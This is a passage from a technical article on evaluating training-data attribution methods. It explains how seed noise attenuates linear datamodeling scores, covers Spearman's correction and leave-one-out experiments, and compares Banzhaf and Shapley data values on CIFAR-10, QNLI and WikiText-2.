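| A, B | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, D | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| A, C | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3 | 2 |
| C, D | −1.5 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |

The method swaps two subsets that are adjacent in the ranking, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. It also exaggerates the differences between subsets, but this does not lower the correlation, which depends only on their order.

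Park and colleagues trained networks on 100 subsets, each with half the training data, using five seeds per subset, and averaged the score over 2,000 test examples. Their method, TRAK, treats a trained network as approximately linear in its weights and applies an existing leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to compressed gradients. It also averages over several networks, because differences between seeds don't come from the training data. TRAK scored about as well as datamodels while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

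### Seed noise with half the data missing

Training on a different random half of the data changes the training set far more than removing one example does. Vary and colleagues measured whether the effect of this change outweighs the seed noise. They trained 28,000 networks, each on a random half of its dataset, and calculated the noise-to-signal ratio λ for each test example. ResNet-9 started from random weights, while BERT and GPT-2 started from pretrained ones. QNLI is a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question.

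| Network and data | Full training set | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Median λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 300 | 40 | 3.43 |
| BERT, QNLI | 50,000 question–sentence pairs | 400 | 20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 4,656 blocks of text | 400 | 20 | 0.39 |

For the median CIFAR-10 test image, changing the seed moves the output more than changing which 25,000 images the network trains on. The variance due to the seed is 3.43 times the variance due to the data, so the standard deviation is about 1.85 times as large.

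The ratios for the language models are much lower, probably in part because all their runs start from the same pretrained weights. The GPT-2 ratio also excludes noise that shifts every subset's output equally, since such shifts don't change how the subsets rank. To remove it, Vary and colleagues used the same 20 seeds for every subset and subtracted each seed's average output before estimating the noise.

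### How the noise lowers a score

The attenuation formula follows from splitting the output into two parts. For a subset S and a seed s, write

f(S, s) = F(S) + ε(S, s),

where F(S) is the average over seeds and ε is what a particular seed adds. By definition, ε averages to zero for every subset. Let σ_F² be the variance of F across subsets and σ_ε² the variance of ε, so that λ = σ_ε²/σ_F². Averaging over R independent seeds leaves F unchanged and divides the noise variance by R, so the measured result has variance

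σ_F² + σ_ε²/R = σ_F² (1 + λ/R).

The noise leaves the covariance with a method's predictions alone, so the measured correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R).

The table shows what a method with a true correlation of 0.50 would score at the three median ratios.

| Seeds per subset | CIFAR-10 (λ = 3.43) | QNLI (λ = 0.19) | WikiText-2 (λ = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
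| 5 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A method that looks better on QNLI than on CIFAR-10 may therefore be equally good on both. With the usual five seeds, even a perfect method would have a correlation of only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. Comparing methods on the same retrained networks is safer, because the noise shrinks every method's correlation for a given test example by the same factor.

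The formula applies to ordinary correlation, but the LDS uses rank correlation. Vary and colleagues convert one to the other by assuming that predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution. This assumption is not exactly true, especially for GPT-2, but the average error it introduced was below 0.006 across 220 combinations of dataset, method and averaging.

### Correcting the score with fewer runs

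Training with more seeds per subset would reduce the problem, but on a fixed budget it would leave fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it, using a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. They train at least two networks with different seeds on each subset, calculate the variance of the outputs between seeds, and average it over all subsets to estimate σ_ε². They then subtract σ_ε²/R from the variance of the subset averages to estimate σ_F², and use this estimate in place of the inflated variance in the correlation.

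For example, with two seeds, λ = 3.43 and σ_F² = 1, the subset averages have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715. A true correlation of 0.50 then appears as 0.50/√2.715, or 0.30. Subtracting the noise variance of 1.715 from 2.715 before computing the correlation restores it to 0.50.

They prove that the error falls at least as fast as N^(−1/3) with plain averaging and N^(−1/2) with the correction, where N is the total number of runs. At those rates, halving the error takes eight times as many runs with plain averaging and four times as many with the correction. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score from two seeds per subset had much less bias than plain averaging over 20 seeds.

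Researchers comparing a new method with published results may prefer to keep the usual five-seed score, including its noise. Vary and colleagues can also estimate that score by correcting the score from two seeds and then applying the attenuation formula with R = 5. This estimate was as accurate as using five seeds, with between 2.1 and 5.2 times fewer runs.

A small number of subsets also biases the rank correlation. With M subsets, the average error is

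3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1),

where ρ is the true rank correlation and τ is Kendall's correlation: the share of pairs of subsets that the method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. If ρ is 0.48 and the data follow a joint bell curve, τ is about 0.33, so the score averages 0.39 with four subsets and 0.48 with 100. Correcting this bias let Vary and colleagues estimate one method's CIFAR-10 score to within about 3% from only four subsets. However, they averaged 40 seeds for each subset, so this took 160 runs, and the 3% is the error relative to the score on their full collection of 300 subsets.

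The predictions are noisy too, because they come from trained networks. Vary and colleagues estimate this noise by comparing predictions from different networks, then use it to forecast how much a method would improve by averaging over more networks. In most cases, two sets of predictions were enough to forecast the score of a much larger average to within 0.008. The version of TRAK that uses a single network was noisier and needed five sets.

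### An estimate for one image

The CIFAR-10 ratio gives a rough estimate of how noisy a single removal is. The estimate is calculated from the result of Vary and colleagues, who did not test it by removing single images. It assumes that the effects of separate images add up and average about zero, that each image is in half the subsets, and that λ is 3.43.

Let s be the typical effect of one image, in the root-mean-square sense. An image that is present half the time contributes a quarter of its squared effect to the variance between subsets. All 50,000 images together contribute

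σ_F² = 50,000 × s²/4 = 12,500 s².

The seed variance is 3.43 times as large:

σ_ε² = 3.43 × 12,500 s² ≈ 42,900 s².

The standard deviation of the seed noise is about 207s, or about 200 times the typical effect of one image, s. With unpaired runs, reducing the standard error to the size of the effect takes 2 × 42,900, or about 86,000, runs with the image and the same number without it. At one minute per run, that takes about four months for one image and one test output.

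By the same calculation, the noise for BERT is about 49 times the typical effect, and each arm needs 4,750 runs. For GPT-2, the noise is about 21 times the typical effect, and each arm needs 900 runs. The GPT-2 run count holds only if the runs are paired by seed, because the GPT-2 ratio leaves out noise that a shared seed would cancel.

Several of the assumptions probably make the CIFAR-10 figure too low. The estimate describes an image's effect in a training set of 25,000. If the effect halves when the set doubles to 50,000 and the noise stays the same, the number of runs rises to about 340,000 per arm. Any variation between subsets caused by interactions between images also inflates s. If a few images have very large effects, s is also larger than the effect of most images. This is common. Park and colleagues note that a test example often depends on only a few training examples. For those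 few, a small number of runs may be enough, as with the memorised images in CIFAR-100. Pairing by seed would also reduce the number of runs, but probably not by much for a network trained from scratch in the standard way.

### Why not train a thousand leave-one-out models?

Removing one example at a time might seem a better way to measure the effects of single examples than removing subsets. A small network can train in two minutes, so training a thousand models, each missing a different example, would take less than a day and a half. The results would be the individual effects themselves, whereas the LDS tests those effects only through sums.

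Each of those thousand results would contain the noise of a single seed. With the CIFAR-10 estimate above, λ for single removals is about 42,900, so a method that predicted every expected effect perfectly would have a correlation of 1/√42,900, or 0.005, with the measured effects. Over a thousand removals, the correlation between unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of 0.03, so one test image would not be enough to distinguish the perfect method from random guessing. If each of the thousand runs instead trained on a random half of the data, the perfect method would have a correlation of about 0.48.

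Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a larger version of this experiment with *dattri*, their software library for comparing attribution methods. For each of two kinds of model, they trained 5,000 copies on a set of 5,000 MNIST images, leaving out one image each time. For logistic regression, every method they tested predicted the effects of single removals better than chance, and most versions of influence functions did very well. For a small three-layer neural network, no method worked well. But when they retrained the same kind of network on random halves of the data, TRAK averaged over 50 models did much better than chance, even though the test used only 50 retrained networks.

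The logistic regression result shows that leave-one-out tests work when the seed hardly matters. Noise probably explains the failure for the neural network, but the experiment cannot confirm this. It used only one network for each missing digit, so poor predictions cannot be distinguished from noisy measurements. Repeating the 5,000 runs with a second set of seeds and correlating the two sets of effects would help settle the question.

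Vary and colleagues' correction would not make such an experiment work, because it would estimate the signal as the difference between two almost equal variances. With two seeds per removal and λ at 42,900, the signal is about one part in 21,000 of the measured variance. Even a rough estimate for one test image would take over a billion removals, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

### Averaging one example's contribution over many subsets

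Subsets can also define the effect of a single example. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, study data valuation, which assigns each training example a value according to how much it improves a model's overall accuracy. Write U(S) for the accuracy after training on subset S. The leave-one-out value compares accuracy with and without example i only when all the other examples are present. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the theory of voting power and cooperative games, averages that comparison over every possible subset of the other n − 1 examples:

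value of i = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × sum over S without i of [U(S with i) − U(S)].

The better-known Shapley value also averages over subsets but gives each subset size the same total weight. Since there are far fewer very small and very large subsets than medium-sized ones, each very small or very large subset gets much more weight than a medium-sized one.

Wang and Jia computed leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values for 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, using five training seeds. The average rank correlation between seeds was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf.

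They attribute the difference to how the subsets are weighted. Noise does the most damage when it affects a heavily weighted subset, so giving every subset the same weight is safest. They measure this with a safety margin, which is the smallest total disturbance to the accuracies that could reverse the order of two examples. It applies to pairs in which one example raises accuracy by at least d more than the other, on average, at every subset size. With n examples, the margin is d for leave-one-out values and 2^(n/2 − 1) × d for Banzhaf values, the largest possible for any value of this general type. With 20 examples, the margins are d for leave-one-out, about 13d for Shapley and 512d for Banzhaf.

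The 512 overstates the practical advantage. The total disturbance is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all 2²⁰ (about a million) subsets. If every accuracy has independent noise with standard deviation σ, that total is about 1,024σ, which exceeds the margin of 512d once σ is more than d/2. So the guarantee does not cover the usual case, in which seed noise is much larger than the difference between two examples. Wang and Jia acknowledge that it is a worst-case guarantee that allows even for deliberately harmful noise. Random errors partly cancel, so averaging usually does much better.

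The more practical advantage is that every run contributes to the estimate for every example, as in Feldman and Zhang's experiments. Wang and Jia include each example in a subset with probability one half, then compare the average accuracy of the networks trained with and without it. They prove that, among values of this type, only the Banzhaf value can be estimated this simply.

In the CIFAR-10 estimate, varying the subsets raises the variance of an attribution output in one run from 42,900s² to 55,400s², because the other images add their own variation to the seed noise. About 111,000 runs with a given image and 111,000 without it would then bring the standard error down to s, the typical effect. But the same 222,000 runs can be used for all 50,000 images, while separate leave-one-out experiments would take more than four billion runs. This fits Park and colleagues' remark that datamodels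 can need hundreds of thousands of runs.

A stable ranking may not be useful. Wang and Jia mislabeled 10% of the training examples, then flagged the 10% with the lowest values. On CIFAR-10, the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabeled with the share of mislabeled examples that are flagged, was 0.22 for Banzhaf, 0.15 for Shapley and 0.09 for leave-one-out. Random flagging would score about 0.10, so leave-one-out did no better than chance, and even Banzhaf missed most of the errors. On several small tabular datasets, Shapley values found more errors than Banzhaf values.

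The Banzhaf value also differs from the leave-one-out effect. Most subsets contain about half the data, so it measures what an example adds to a dataset half the size. As with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores, an image with a near-copy can therefore have a substantial value even if removing it from the full dataset would change nothing.

### Good subset scores and bad single scores

The LDS has a more general version of this problem, since a method can predict the outputs for subsets well while giving almost no information about most examples. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 images have effects of +30 or −30 on some output, and the rest have effects of +1 or −1. The 500 account for about 90% of the variance between random subsets. A method that scores those 500 correctly and gives every other image a score of zero would have a correlation of √0.90, or about 0.95, even without seed noise.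 Its scores would not show whether any one of the other 49,500 images raises or lowers the output.

If two training images are near-copies, a perfect leave-one-out method may give both a score of zero, since removing either one alone changes nothing. But about a quarter of random halves of the training set contain neither image, and the method will mispredict the output of models trained on those halves.

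Researchers also tune methods to score well on the LDS. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, found that raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score of one version of influence functions. The best settings differed between datasets and networks. The damping that best predicts the effect of removing half the data may not be the best for predicting the effect of removing one example, and the LDS would not show the difference.

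Removing smaller groups would make the LDS a closer test of the effect of removing one example, but seed noise soon dominates the results. The table extends the CIFAR-10 estimate to smaller removals, assuming that s and the seed noise stay the same. The last column shows how many seeds per removal are needed for a perfect method to reach a correlation of 0.9.

| Images removed | Estimated λ | Seeds per removal |
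|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 3.4 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 9.5 | 41 |
| 500 | 87 | 370 |
| 50 | 860 | 3,700 |
| 1 | 42,900 | 183,000 |

MAGIC fixes the seed, so it doesn't need to average over many training runs, but its high scores also come from removing groups of examples. A well-funded CIFAR-10 experiment testing predictions of the average over seeds probably couldn't use groups much smaller than a few hundred images, unless the researchers chose examples they already expected to have large effects.
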